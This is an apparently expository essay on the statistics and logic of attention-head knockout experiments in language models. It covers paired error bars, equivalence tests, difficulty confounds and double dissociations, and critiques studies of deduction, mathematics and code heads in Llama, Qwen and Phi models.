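If 25 answers change from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, the drop is still 3 points, but its standard error is only 1.2 points. The 95% interval, 0.7 to 5.3 points, no longer includes zero. Pairing helps because the other 465 questions, however easy or hard, contribute nothing to the difference.

When a model samples its answers at random, it can get the same question right on one run and wrong on the next. Averaging the scores of several answers to each question reduces this noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, pairing alone left a standard error of about 4 points, while pairing and averaging together reduced it to 1 or 2.

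These formulas underestimate the standard error when questions come in related groups. DROP, a reading benchmark, has 9,622 questions on 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The same correction applies to deduction puzzles that share a set of rules. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

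An error bar may also measure variation from something other than the choice of questions. The margins that Bair and colleagues report are standard deviations across three random seeds, so the margin of 6.8 on their 40.6-point GSM8K drop doesn't show how much the drop would vary with new questions.

Selectivity needs its own error bar, because a significant drop on the target and a non-significant drop on the control don't establish that the two drops differ significantly. Suppose the target loses 8 points and the control 4, each with a standard error of 3. Only the target drop is significant, but the difference between the drops is 4 points with a standard error of $\sqrt{3^2+3^2}$, or 4.2, so it could easily be due to chance. For retained performance, where the formulas are more complicated, researchers can use the bootstrap. They draw questions at random with replacement, recalculate the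 selectivity measure, repeat this thousands of times and see how widely the results spread.

Neuropsychologists face a similar problem when they compare one patient with a small group of healthy people. *Wanted* (2003), a paper on defining dissociations in single patients, tests both the patient's deficit and the difference between tasks with the t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in a small control group. With five comparison sets of heads whose scores roughly follow a bell curve, the discovered set's score must lie about 3.0 standard deviations from their average to be significant at the 5% level, rather than the 1.96 required if that average and spread were treated as exact.

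### Showing that a control survived

A paper that reports "no significant drop" on MMLU may have used too few questions. Miller gives a formula for the smallest effect a test is likely to detect. A real drop has to be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% significance level. In the example above, with 500 questions, this is 8.5 points without pairing and 3.3 points with it. In another of Miller's examples, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing evaluation results, cites a 2020 finding by Card and colleagues that many standard test sets are too small to detect the effects papers claim.

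Unlike a standard significance test, an equivalence test assumes that the control score changed by more than a negligible amount unless the data show otherwise. The researchers first choose a margin, the largest drop they would still consider negligible. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the drop and conclude that any change is negligible only if the whole interval lies within the margin. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a fall larger than the margin and one against a rise larger than it.

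Suppose the margin for a negligible drop is 2 points, the MMLU score falls by 0.8 points, and 7% of answers change. With 500 questions, the interval runs from a rise of 1.1 points to a fall of 2.7. The drop isn't statistically significant, but we can't rule out a fall of more than 2 points, so the result is inconclusive. On the full test set, the interval runs from a fall of 0.4 points to a fall of 1.2, so the drop is significant but small enough to count as negligible.

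Researchers have to fix the margin in advance. Otherwise, someone who finds an upper limit of 2.7 could declare that anything below 3 is negligible. The margin should also reflect the size of the claimed effect. If removing the heads reduces the model's performance on deduction by 60%, a 5% loss on a control hardly affects the conclusion, but if it reduces it by only 10%, a 5% loss is half as large as the effect. Setting the margin in terms of retained performance keeps it from being too generous on hard tasks. A 2-point drop on MMLU is 5% of the model's above-chance score when it starts at 65%, but 40% when it starts at 30%.

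*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses equivalence bounds fixed in advance. It also adds a null test, which compares two samples of answers from the same model. Because the true difference is zero, a method that repeatedly detects differences in this test has underestimated the noise. A knockout study can include the same test by running the intact model twice.

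### Floors, ceilings and difficulty

Chance-corrected scores with tight error bars can still suggest selectivity where there is none. Tasks differ in difficulty, and the same damage lowers some scores more than others. A common model of test performance makes this precise. If a model has ability $a$ and a task has difficulty $d$, the probability of a correct answer, leaving out guessing, is:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-d)}}$$

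Now suppose a knockout reduces ability by exactly 1 on every task:

| Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop | Retained performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 94.7% | 3.3 points | 97% |
| 80% | 59.5% | 20.5 points | 74% |
| 50% | 26.9% | 23.1 points | 54% |
| 10% | 3.9% | 6.1 points | 39% |

If the control starts at 98% and the target at 50%, $S_{\text{average}}$ is 43 points, although the knockout has done the same damage to both. The easy control is close to the ceiling, where the model can lose some ability without its score falling much. A control that starts at 10% is close to the floor and can lose only a few points however severe the damage is, so it can also look unharmed if only raw drops are reported. The floor effect is visible in retained performance, but the ceiling effect is not.

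A floor effect also limits the difference in differences. If removing either set of heads reduces the target score to chance, the difference in differences can't show which set matters more to the target.

Damage curves can help show whether a control benchmark holds up only because it is easier than the target. If so, its score should start to fall later than the target score as researchers remove more heads from the ranking, then follow a similar path. In one set of results from Bair and colleagues, removing one to five mathematics heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its GSM8K score from 78.5% to 50.4%, 47.8%, 44.7%, 38.9% and 30.1%. The average drop on the four controls grew only from 0.0 to 1.1 points.

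Removing random heads produces a second curve for comparison. Suppose removing ten discovered heads brings deduction down to 60% and leaves MMLU at 61%. The researchers then remove random heads until deduction also falls to 60%. If MMLU is again at 61%, the discovered heads are no more selective than random ones, and removing them just does more damage per head. If MMLU has fallen to 45%, the discovered heads are selective. The difficulty of deduction can't explain the difference in MMLU scores, because the deduction score is the same in both cases.

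**Matched items** control for difficulty more directly. Researchers pick target and control questions on which the intact model does equally well, such as those it answers correctly in 60 to 80% of repeated attempts. They need fresh attempts for the test itself, since some questions will have landed in that range by luck. Even without this selection, Llama-3.1-8B's scores on GSM8K (78.5%) and HellaSwag (79.3%) roughly match. Zeroing the mathematics heads lowered its average HellaSwag score only to 78.5%, so a difference in overall difficulty probably doesn't explain the collapse on GSM8K. However, questions matched for accuracy can still differ in answer length, and GSM8K requires many written steps.

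### What a double dissociation adds

Neuropsychologists have argued about unequal difficulty for decades. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, give the example of a person with a damaged knee who can walk normally but has trouble running. We can't conclude that walking doesn't involve the knee, because running demands more of it. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice likewise argued that if two mental abilities share a system and one needs more of its resources, an injury can remove that one and leave the other intact.

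In a double dissociation, one injury impairs ability 1 and spares ability 2, while a different injury does the reverse. This rules out the explanation that one ability is merely more demanding than the other. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the classic example: damage to Broca's area impairs producing speech, and damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding it. If producing speech were merely more demanding, no injury should impair understanding and leave production intact.

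For a knockout study, this means finding a second set of heads that serves the control task. Random comparison heads can't do this job, since they aren't supposed to harm anything in particular. Ma and colleagues' results for retrieval and recall heads in Qwen come close to the pattern. An invented example with deduction and arithmetic shows it in terms of retained performance:

| | Deduction | Arithmetic |
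|---|---|---|
| **Intact model** | 100% | 100% |
| **Deduction heads removed** | 30% | 80% |
| **Arithmetic heads removed** | 80% | 30% |

Neither task is simply more fragile than the other, because each survives a knockout that ruins the other.

The psychologists John Dunn and Kim Kirsner pointed out in 1988 that this reasoning holds only if more of the shared resource helps both tasks. If it helped one and hindered the other, a single resource could produce both halves of the pattern. They proposed a stricter criterion, the reversed association, in which scores on two tasks move together between some conditions and in opposite directions between others. The invented results meet this criterion, because removing the deduction heads from the intact model lowers both scores, while replacing that knockout with the arithmetic one raises the deduction score and lowers the arithmetic score. Kadlec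 and van Rooij, who endorse the framework, say that a reversed association is enough to infer at least two underlying processes.

### Why it doesn't prove separate modules

Even if there are two processes, it doesn't follow that one is for deduction and the other for arithmetic. Chater argues that double dissociations aren't generally a reliable guide to the structure of the mind, and that each case must be judged on its merits and alongside other evidence.

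The best-known demonstration is David Plaut's *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995). Plaut damaged a small neural network that pronounces written words by way of their meanings. The network came from *Deep dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993), which used it to model a reading disorder. It represents concrete words such as "rope" with more features of meaning than abstract words such as "role". Its feed-forward connections lead from spelling to meaning, and its recurrent connections clean up the meaning once it is partly active. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words depend less on the feed-forward connections because they have more features for the recurrent connections to work with. Damaging the feed-forward connections therefore mostly harms abstract words, and damaging the recurrent connections mostly harms concrete words. This is a double dissociation, even though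 both kinds of word use both kinds of connection.

Knocking out two sets of attention heads could produce a double dissociation even if both tasks need both sets. Suppose one set retrieves text from the prompt and the other keeps track of intermediate results, and both deduction and arithmetic need both. If deduction relies more on retrieval and arithmetic more on tracking, knocking out the two sets will produce a double dissociation. This result would show only that the tasks depend on the sets to different degrees.

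Plaut's network also produced double dissociations by chance. Random damage to the same group of connections sometimes harmed abstract words more and sometimes concrete words. Malharin and colleagues repeated the test in a simpler network that linked the spellings of 80 words directly to 113 features of meaning. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. When they damaged the connections from spelling to meaning, most of the 100 networks did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete ones. Damage to the recurrent connections hurt concrete words more in all but a few borderline cases.

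*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* reports apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism and attributes them to the two tails of a bell curve. A researcher who knocked out hundreds of random head sets and reported the two most lopsided results would also find an apparent double dissociation. Choosing both sets before the test and using fresh questions removes this problem, but not the problem of shared processes, since Plaut's difference between the two kinds of connection also held on average.

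Even in a modular system, the pattern of damage may not match the modules. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematic damage to a simple electrical system and concludes that double dissociations typically won't reveal a system's modules.

Recent work on language models suggests a similar mix of specialisation and sharing. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports that knockouts can isolate distinct circuits for functions such as grammatical fluency, but that the resulting impairments are highly entangled. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) compares the kinds of error caused by damaging attention with those caused by damaging feed-forward layers. Feed-forward damage tended to produce vague or formulaic text that drifted from the prompt, while attention damage produced different symptoms. Recording the kinds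 of error can therefore distinguish two knockouts that lower a score by the same amount.

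## A worked case: deductive reasoning heads in four models

Nguyen and colleagues' deduction study is a useful example because it includes both comparison heads and a general-knowledge control. Published in May 2026, it covers four open models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, and Microsoft's Phi-4. The study gives strong evidence that the heads matter for deduction, but much weaker evidence that they matter specifically for deduction, and some of its results suggest that they don't.

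### The puzzles and their notation

To find the heads, Nguyen and colleagues generated puzzles in which capital letters stand for statements. Each puzzle lists 8 to 18 facts and rules, such as "B is true" and "If B, M then H", and asks whether one letter is true. The letters have no meaning, so general knowledge doesn't help. Each prompt also contains two to nine solved examples.

The solutions use a notation from an earlier paper by Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2025), *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning*. Every fact and rule has a number, and the model keeps a running list of what it has established, called the knowledge base or KB. Suppose a puzzle gives the facts B and M and three rules: Rule3 derives T from B, Rule4 derives R from T, and Rule5 derives H from B and M together. The question is whether R is true. A slightly shortened solution looks like this:

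```
KB = {B, M}
F(KB['B'], Rule3) => 'T'
KB = {B, M, T}
F(KB['B', 'M'], Rule5) => 'H'
KB = {B, M, T, H}
F(KB['T'], Rule4) => 'R'
```

Each line that begins with F is one inference step and lists the premises, the rule and the conclusion, in that order. The solution is breadth-first. It uses the original facts before any derived ones, so it derives H, which turns out to be useless. A depth-first solution would use T immediately and reach R in two steps.

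Nguyen and colleagues discarded puzzles whose question the rules couldn't settle. Since the rules contain no negation, the right verdict on the remaining puzzles should always be "True", and a model could get full marks by always answering "True". They avoided this problem by measuring step accuracy, the proportion of inference steps that are correct. With all heads intact, Qwen3-8B scored about 65% and Llama about 50%.

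### Three decisions in each step

They then looked for the points in a solution where the models were least certain. Using 50 prompts, they recorded the probability that each model gave to the correct tokens and counted anything below 0.8 as uncertain. In all four models, most of the uncertain tokens belonged to three decisions, which the second step above illustrates:

1. **Selecting a premise.** The model has to start with B.
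2. **Ending premise selection.** After B, it has to add M instead of closing the bracket.
3. **Selecting a rule.** It has to write the number 5 after "Rule".

The conclusion H is easier, because the model only has to look up Rule5 and copy the letter at the end.

A low probability may partly reflect uncertainty about the order of the steps rather than their validity, so it doesn't always mean that the logic is hard. At the start of the second step, T would also be a valid premise, since Rule4 applies to it. B is the expected choice only because the solved examples follow a breadth-first order.

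### Finding the heads

Nguyen and colleagues then used activation patching on pairs of prompts that differ only in text that changes one decision. They patched each head in two places. Patching at the altered text finds what they call reading heads, and patching at the token just before the decision finds decision heads. They also made a fourth kind of pair to find heads that follow the order of the solved examples.

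| Decision | Difference between the two prompts | Reading heads | Decision heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting a premise | One of the facts | Read the fact | Select the premise |
| Ending premise selection | Whether a one-premise or a two-premise rule applies | Read the rule's condition | Match the condition to known facts |
| Selecting a rule | The condition of the rule in use | Read the rule | Select the rule |
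| Following a strategy | The order of steps in the solved examples | Read the strategy | Carry out the strategy |

In every model, the reading heads were concentrated in earlier layers than the decision heads. The heads that select a rule were the most sharply concentrated. The top head had an average indirect effect of more than 30 percentage points in Llama and more than 12 in the Qwen models. So Llama seems to rely heavily on one head for this decision, although none of the knockouts removed that head alone.

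The ranking swaps tokens instead of adding noise, as Zhang and Nanda recommend, but it measures probabilities instead of the logit differences they recommend, so it may have missed some heads. Missing heads would weaken a claim to have found the whole circuit more than a claim that these heads are necessary, and the study doesn't test whether the heads are sufficient. The prompt pairs used for ranking were separate from the puzzles used for testing, so selection bias shouldn't be a serious problem.

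### How many heads they removed

For each decision, Nguyen and colleagues removed the top five reading heads and the top five decision heads, or the top eight of each in the larger Phi-4. They tested each decision's set separately and then removed all three sets together. For comparison, they removed 3% of all heads at random, repeated this three times and averaged the results. They knocked out a head by setting its output to zero at every token of both the prompt and the answer.

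The paper gives the set sizes as approximate percentages, 1% for one decision and 3% for all three. The models' published designs allow us to convert these into heads:

| Model | All heads | One decision | All three, at most | Random set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 10 | 30 | 31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 10 | 30 | 35 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,152 | 10 | 30 | 35 |
| Phi-4 | 1,600 | 16 | 48 | 48 |

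The number of different heads is smaller, because some heads have more than one role. In Llama, the same three heads are among the top heads for reading facts, rules and rule conditions, so the three sets together contain at most 24 different heads, or 2.3% of the total. In the Qwen models, the overlap is mostly among decision heads. Because of this overlap, the random sets are larger than the sets they are compared with, which makes the comparison stricter than it looks. In Llama, the overlap also means that every single-decision knockout removes the same three reading heads.

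### The collapse in deduction

Removing all three sets reduced step accuracy on the puzzles to nearly zero in all four models. Removing one set also did more damage than removing three times as many random heads. This is good evidence that the heads are necessary for solving the puzzles when the rest of the model is unchanged. Accumulated errors are an unlikely explanation, because a slight general weakness might ruin many long solutions but wouldn't make nearly every individual step wrong.

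The damage also extended to ProntoQA and ProofWriter, which use ordinary words instead of letters. In *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention*, the same three researchers had tested the intact Phi-4 with the same notation:

| Phi-4 | Questions | Guessing | Intact | After the knockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA | 500 | 50% | 99.4% | 44.6% |
| ProofWriter | 600 | 33.3% | 76.3% | 29.2% |

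With the earlier scores as the baseline, retained performance is about −11% on ProntoQA and −10% on ProofWriter. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the remaining correct answers mainly to guessing. They report similar behaviour in the other models and say that the damaged models keep the format of a solution without reasoning meaningfully.

Guessing doesn't fully explain these scores, though. If the damaged model answered the same questions at random, it would score this far from chance only about 2% of the time on ProntoQA and 3% on ProofWriter. Some responses may have contained no readable answer. If about one in nine were unreadable on ProntoQA and one in eight on ProofWriter, and the rest were guesses, the scores would be almost exactly as reported. Alternatively, the damaged model may favour one answer that is right less often than the others. Counting the unreadable responses would show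 which explanation is correct and how well the model still follows the answer format.

### Two accounts of the MMLU result

Nguyen and colleagues describe "only a slight decrease" in MMLU scores in their introduction. In their results section, however, they report that removing all three sets of heads lowered MMLU scores substantially more than removing the same proportion of random heads, and they conclude that the deduction heads also contribute to retrieving and applying general knowledge.

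Both descriptions could be accurate. Suppose MMLU accuracy starts at 65% and falls to 64% without the random heads and to 61% without the deduction heads. The 4-point loss is small compared with the collapse in deduction, but four times the loss from removing random heads. The model has kept 90% of its above-chance performance, so the damage is still highly selective. If accuracy fell to 45% instead, the model would have lost half of that performance, and calling the heads specific to deduction would be hard to justify. The paper plots the MMLU scores but gives no numbers for them in its text, so the size of the effect is hard to judge from its argument.

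Either way, the study supports the claim that these heads matter more for deduction than for MMLU, and more for MMLU than random heads do. The second part, which the introduction leaves out, keeps the result from being the clean pattern that the two-by-two comparison is meant to detect.

The results for single decisions need a similar correction. Removing one decision's heads lowered MMLU scores about as much as removing random heads, and Nguyen and colleagues infer that each set alone has limited impact on general knowledge. But the random sets were about three times as large. In Llama, removing 10 chosen heads lowered the score roughly as much as removing 31 random ones. If the damage is proportional to the number of heads removed, each chosen head matters about three times as much to MMLU as a random one.

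This may also explain why removing the three sets together did so much more damage. Suppose removing the random heads lowers the MMLU score by 1 point, and removing any one of the three sets does too. If the losses simply add up, removing all three sets lowers the score by about 3 points, or somewhat less if the sets share heads. That is about three times the random loss, even with no extra effect from combining the sets.

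The calculation is valid only if removing random heads clearly lowers the MMLU score. If the score barely changes, "comparable" damage could just mean that both losses are too small to distinguish from noise, and the ratio per head would be meaningless. One could settle this with little compute by removing random sets of the same size as a single decision's set (10 heads in three of the models and 16 in Phi-4) and comparing the answers question by question.

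### Where the MMLU damage might come from

The loss on MMLU could fit the deduction account, since a deduction circuit ought to help with the test's logic questions. But Formal Logic makes up less than 1% of the test, so even a 50-point fall there would lower the average by less than half a point. Mathematics has more questions and could account for more of the loss. Scores by subject would show whether history and law scores also fell.

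It's also possible that the heads match content to labels. On MMLU, the model has to find the letter beside the right answer, and in the puzzles it has to find the number beside the right rule. Heads that do this matching would help with both tasks without doing any logic, and they would probably rank high for selecting a rule. Asking the damaged model which letter labels a given word would test this directly.

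Zeroing could also be responsible, since it removes constant outputs that the rest of the model may need. Nguyen and colleagues used no other method, so we don't know how much of either loss comes from removing those constants.

Repeating the knockout with each head's output replaced by its average over mixed prompts could therefore strengthen the case that the heads are specific to deduction. If deduction still collapsed while MMLU recovered, the original damage to general knowledge would have come mostly from removing the constant part of the heads' output, and the heads would look more specific than they do now. If both recovered, the original collapse in deduction would be little evidence about the information that the heads carry.

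### Deduction or lookup

The most serious gap is that the study has no control for lookup. Half of the removed roles are reading roles by the study's own description, and the notation requires constant retrieval. To use Rule5, the model has to find the rule's text much earlier in the prompt, check the rule's condition against the list of known facts and copy its conclusion. A model that couldn't retrieve text would fail at nearly every step, even if it could reason well.

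*Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention*, an earlier paper on the same notation, gives some reason to take this seriously. It describes heads in Qwen3-8B that copy newly derived statements into the knowledge base. In the larger Qwen3-32B, strengthening attention between each rule's number and the rule's text raised ProofWriter accuracy from 79.7% to 82.5%, which suggests that looking up rules limits performance there. Phi-4's score stayed at 76.3%, so the same may not hold for every model.

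A separate lookup task with the same rules could fill the gap, but the puzzles already contain a simple version, since the conclusion of each step is a lookup once the model has chosen the rule. Researchers could give the damaged model a correct solution up to the words "Rule5) =>" and record the probability of H. They could then stop the solution at each of the three decisions and record the probability of the correct choice. If the model still retrieves H but can't choose the premise or the rule, the heads do more than retrieve text. If it can't retrieve H either, they may just be retrieval heads.

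Every measurement starts from a correct solution, so no earlier mistake can affect it. The prompts, notation and length are also the same throughout. The conclusions are easy for intact models, so the test should record probabilities as well as whether each answer is right.

The same measurements would test whether the three sets have separate roles. Overall step accuracy can't settle this because it doesn't show which decision failed. Nguyen and colleagues describe a "sparse and modular" architecture, but they also report that many heads have several roles. *How to think step-by-step* (2024), an earlier study of chain-of-thought reasoning, found that the heads it identified for inductive reasoning could also handle decision-making and copying. The two studies use different tasks and methods, so this doesn't refute the claim of modularity, but it does show that a head's label may describe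 only the subtask on which researchers found it.

If the sets are separate, removing the rule-selection heads should lower the probability of the right rule more than the probability of the right premise, and removing the premise-selection heads should do the reverse. Each knockout would have to leave in the heads that the sets share, as in Yin and Steinhardt's second round of knockouts, because removing them could make all three sets look alike.

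### Changing the notation

Removing the heads ruined performance on ProntoQA and ProofWriter, which shows that their role extends beyond the meaningless-letter puzzles researchers used to find them. Both benchmarks use sentences about people and animals. ProofWriter also includes rules with negative conclusions and questions that the rules can't settle, neither of which appears in the puzzles.

But the benchmark prompts kept the puzzles' symbolic notation, with numbered rules, a knowledge base and solved examples. ProntoQA also resembles the puzzles in its logic. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022), which introduced it, notes that its analysis covers only modus ponens (concluding B from A and "if A then B"), proofs of at most five steps and simple sentences. The heads could support deduction regardless of notation, or they could support the use of this particular notation.

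The notation makes a large difference to intact models. In the 2025 paper, Nguyen and colleagues compared it with ordinary chain-of-thought and with giving an answer directly:

| Model and benchmark | Answer only | Ordinary chain-of-thought | Symbolic notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ProntoQA | 51.8% | 74.0% | 89.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ProofWriter | 36.8% | 44.8% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, ProntoQA | 80.8% | 95.8% | 97.2% |
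| Qwen3-8B, ProofWriter | 60.0% | 57.8% | 78.7% |

The notation was designed partly to strengthen the behaviour of induction heads, so some of the discovered heads may just help the model imitate the solved examples, whatever those examples are about. Damaged models still keep the format, which is evidence against the simplest version of this worry because it shows they can imitate the layout. But they might no longer be able to imitate subtler patterns, such as how the examples choose a premise.

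Qwen3-8B on ProntoQA is the best case for testing whether the heads are necessary for more than the symbolic notation. It scores almost as well with ordinary chain-of-thought as with the notation, so a knockout could lower accuracy substantially in either format. If accuracy fell to about 50% in both, the heads would be necessary for more than the notation. If it fell only with the notation, the claim about deduction would be too broad. Llama on ProofWriter would be a poor choice because it scores only about 11 points above guessing with ordinary chain-of-thought.

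Qwen3-8B also scores 80.8% on ProntoQA without writing out any reasoning, so it must be able to reach the answer within a single prediction. Testing the damaged model in this format would remove both the notation and the long answer. A fall to chance would be the strongest evidence yet for a deduction circuit. If the score stayed about the same, the heads would be necessary for writing out the steps but not for all the deduction the model can do.

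### The random comparison

With only three random draws, the p-value for any one model can't be lower than 0.25. Agreement between models gives stronger evidence. If all four show the same result and count as independent tests, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 256, or 1 in 64 if the two related Qwen models count as one test. Both figures assume that, in every model, knocking out the chosen heads has a larger effect than each of the three random draws, whereas Nguyen and colleagues compare it with the average of the three.

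More draws would probably confirm the collapse on the puzzles that the study already shows. They matter more for MMLU, where the differences are smaller and a single unlucky draw could shift the average. The draws also came uniformly from the whole model, so sets matched by layer would make a fairer comparison. Testing 99 such sets should be feasible because the puzzles are short and easy to generate.

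### The missing strategy heads

Nguyen and colleagues also claim that the higher layers coordinate a general strategy for working through a puzzle, such as breadth-first search. This is their boldest conclusion and has the least support from the knockouts, because the combined set leaves out the heads chosen for reading and carrying out the strategy. A few may have been knocked out anyway, if they also ranked high for another role. The evidence comes from patching, which shows that some heads respond to the order of steps in the solved examples and affect the next premise, but not that the model needs those heads.

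Removing the strategy heads would be an unusually clear test, because a model can change its strategy and still reason correctly. In the puzzle above, breadth-first and depth-first search both reach R. If these heads affect only the strategy, the model without them should still write valid steps and reach the right answer, but it should stop following the order in the examples. Scoring each step's validity and order separately would show whether this happens. If the steps became invalid, the heads would be doing something more basic than choosing the next step.

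## Knockouts of arithmetic, code and recall components

Nguyen and colleagues needed specially built pairs of puzzles to find their deduction heads, whereas Bair and colleagues needed only a benchmark and a way to score it. This let them look for heads that support mathematics, coding, swearing and rhyming in six Llama and Qwen models. Removing five heads cut every model's mathematics score by about half or more but hardly affected scores on four general benchmarks. The results for code depend heavily on the model family. Two smaller studies from 2025 cover recall, grammar and arithmetic, but their evidence is much weaker.

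### Searching for heads in groups

Removing each head in Llama-3.1-8B separately takes 1,024 runs of a benchmark. Bair and colleagues needed only 100 to 400 runs because they used compressed sensing, a signal-processing technique that recovers a long list of numbers from a few measurements when almost all the numbers are close to zero. In each run they removed a random group of heads and recorded the model's accuracy, then worked out which heads best explained the drops in accuracy.

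Suppose a model has six heads and scores 80% when intact. Four runs give these results:

| Run | Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 50% |
| 2 | 2, 4, 5 | 40% |
| 3 | 1, 5, 6 | 70% |
| 4 | 3, 4, 6 | 80% |

The score didn't drop in the fourth run, so heads 3, 4 and 6 probably don't matter. If they don't, the drops in the other runs were 30 points from removing heads 1 and 2, 40 from removing heads 2 and 5, and 10 from removing heads 1 and 5. The only solution is that removing head 2 lowers the score by 30 points, removing head 5 lowers it by 10, and removing head 1 has no effect.

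Without the assumption about heads 3, 4 and 6, other solutions fit too. Heads 1 and 4 might cost 5 points each, head 2 might cost 25 and head 5 might cost 10, while removing head 6 raises accuracy by 5. The method prefers the first solution because its effects add up to 40 points instead of 50. It does this with Lasso regression:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x}\; \frac{1}{2M}\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x \rVert_1$$

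$y$ lists the accuracies from $M$ runs, $\beta_0$ is the baseline accuracy, and $x$ lists the estimated effect of removing each head. $\Phi$ is a table of ones and zeros showing which heads each run removed. The first term grows with the mismatch between the predicted and measured accuracies, the second grows with the total size of the effects, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The heads with the most negative effects become the target set.

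The search assumes sparsity, meaning that only a few heads matter for a task, and additivity, meaning that removing a group costs roughly the sum of what its members cost alone. Two slower searches that Bair and colleagues ran on Llama-3.1-8B provide a check on additivity. One removes each head alone and takes the five that cost most. The other, a greedy search, removes the most costly head, tests all the others again with that head gone, and repeats this until it has five. If effects simply added up, both would pick the same heads. The table gives the points lost after removing the five heads that each search found:

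| Search | Runs | GSM8K | MBPP | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each head alone | 1,024 | 47.9 | 17.0 | 59.9 | 43.4 |
| Greedy | 5,120 | 55.4 | 20.0 | 87.5 | 59.3 |
| Compressed sensing | 100–200 | 48.4 | 16.0 | 85.4 | 34.5 |

The greedy search found a more damaging set every time. Noise may explain some of this, particularly for swearing, where the score counts swear words in answers to just 12 prompts. But the gaps suggest that heads interact. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) likewise finds that a head's role in the Llama 3 family depends on which other heads are active.

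The final knockout removes all five heads together and measures their joint effect, so it doesn't rely on additivity. If the search misjudges some heads, it will usually pick a weaker set, and the knockout will understate the effect of removing the best five.

### Mathematics and code in six models

Bair and colleagues searched on 100 GSM8K problems for mathematics heads and 100 MBPP problems for coding heads, then tested the knockouts on the full benchmarks. These are their average scores over three searches, with the loss as a share of the original score:

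| Model | GSM8K | Share lost | MBPP | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.9% → 10.1% | 69% | 32.2% → 25.3% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.7% → 24.8% | 62% | 46.2% → 35.8% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.5% → 37.8% | 52% | 58.4% → 46.7% | 20% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 63.5% → 31.9% | 50% | 53.6% → 4.6% | 91% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.6% → 22.1% | 73% | 37.6% → 2.7% | 93% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 45.8% → 22.5% | 51% | 36.0% → 0.0% | 100% |

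The study reports degradation of up to 60%, measured in percentage points. This figure comes from Qwen-2.5-7B, whose GSM8K score fell by 60.5 points, a relative drop of 73%. An earlier version of the paper gave 65%, also in points.

In their summary for general readers, Bair and colleagues write that five heads can be "responsible for a model's ability to do math". This is too strong for Llama-3.1-8B, which still solves more than a third of the problems without them. Elsewhere they describe the heads more carefully as necessary but not sufficient. The model almost certainly couldn't solve a word problem with only these five heads, since it also has to read the question and write out a solution.

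The Qwen code results need further checking. Before any knockout, the 14B model scores lower than the 3B model on both code benchmarks, although it does much better on MMLU (78.8% against 65.5%). This is probably because the scoring program can't parse many of its answers. A knockout could make this problem worse, and an average of exactly zero on MBPP is what we would expect if the damaged model no longer wrote code in a form the program could run. Counting the answers that contain runnable code would show whether the model had lost the ability to program or only the required format.

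### Do the heads work on a second benchmark?

If the heads serve mathematics in general, removing them should also hurt on a benchmark that played no part in the search. Bair and colleagues tested the GSM8K heads on Arithmetic, a set of plain calculations, and the MBPP heads on HumanEval's 164 programming problems. They report these results for the Llama models:

| Model | Arithmetic, GSM8K heads removed | HumanEval, MBPP heads removed |
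|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51.7% → 49.7% | 31.1% → 29.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68.3% → 14.7% | 51.2% → 47.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.3% → 25.1% | 68.3% → 51.6% |

The damage to Arithmetic in the two larger models is some of the best evidence in the study. It can't come from small errors adding up over a long written solution, because the score is based on the probability the model assigns to each possible answer. Conversely, removing heads chosen on Arithmetic lowered Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score by 37.5 points.

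In Llama-3.2-1B, however, the GSM8K heads hardly matter for Arithmetic. In the published lists, the GSM8K and Arithmetic searches share two of their top five heads in each of the two larger models but none in this one, which may explain the difference. The shared heads may do the calculating, and the others may help read a word problem or set out the solution. Removing only the shared heads, and then only the unshared ones, would test this, much as Yin and Steinhardt did with induction heads.

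The evidence for transfer is less convincing for code. The two smaller models solve only about seven and three fewer problems. Only the 16.7-point fall in Llama-3.1-8B is large enough to support a claim about programming beyond MBPP.

### When the controls fell too

After the removal of mathematics heads, no control benchmark fell by more than 2.4 points in any model. The other abilities produced more side effects. In six of the 24 combinations of model and ability, at least one control fell by 3 points or more:

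| Model | Heads removed | Controls that fell by at least 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Swearing | MMLU (4.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rhyming | ARC Challenge (3.9), HellaSwag (3.1) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Coding | HellaSwag (9.1), BoolQ (3.9) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Rhyming | HellaSwag (9.9) |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | Coding | MMLU (3.2) |
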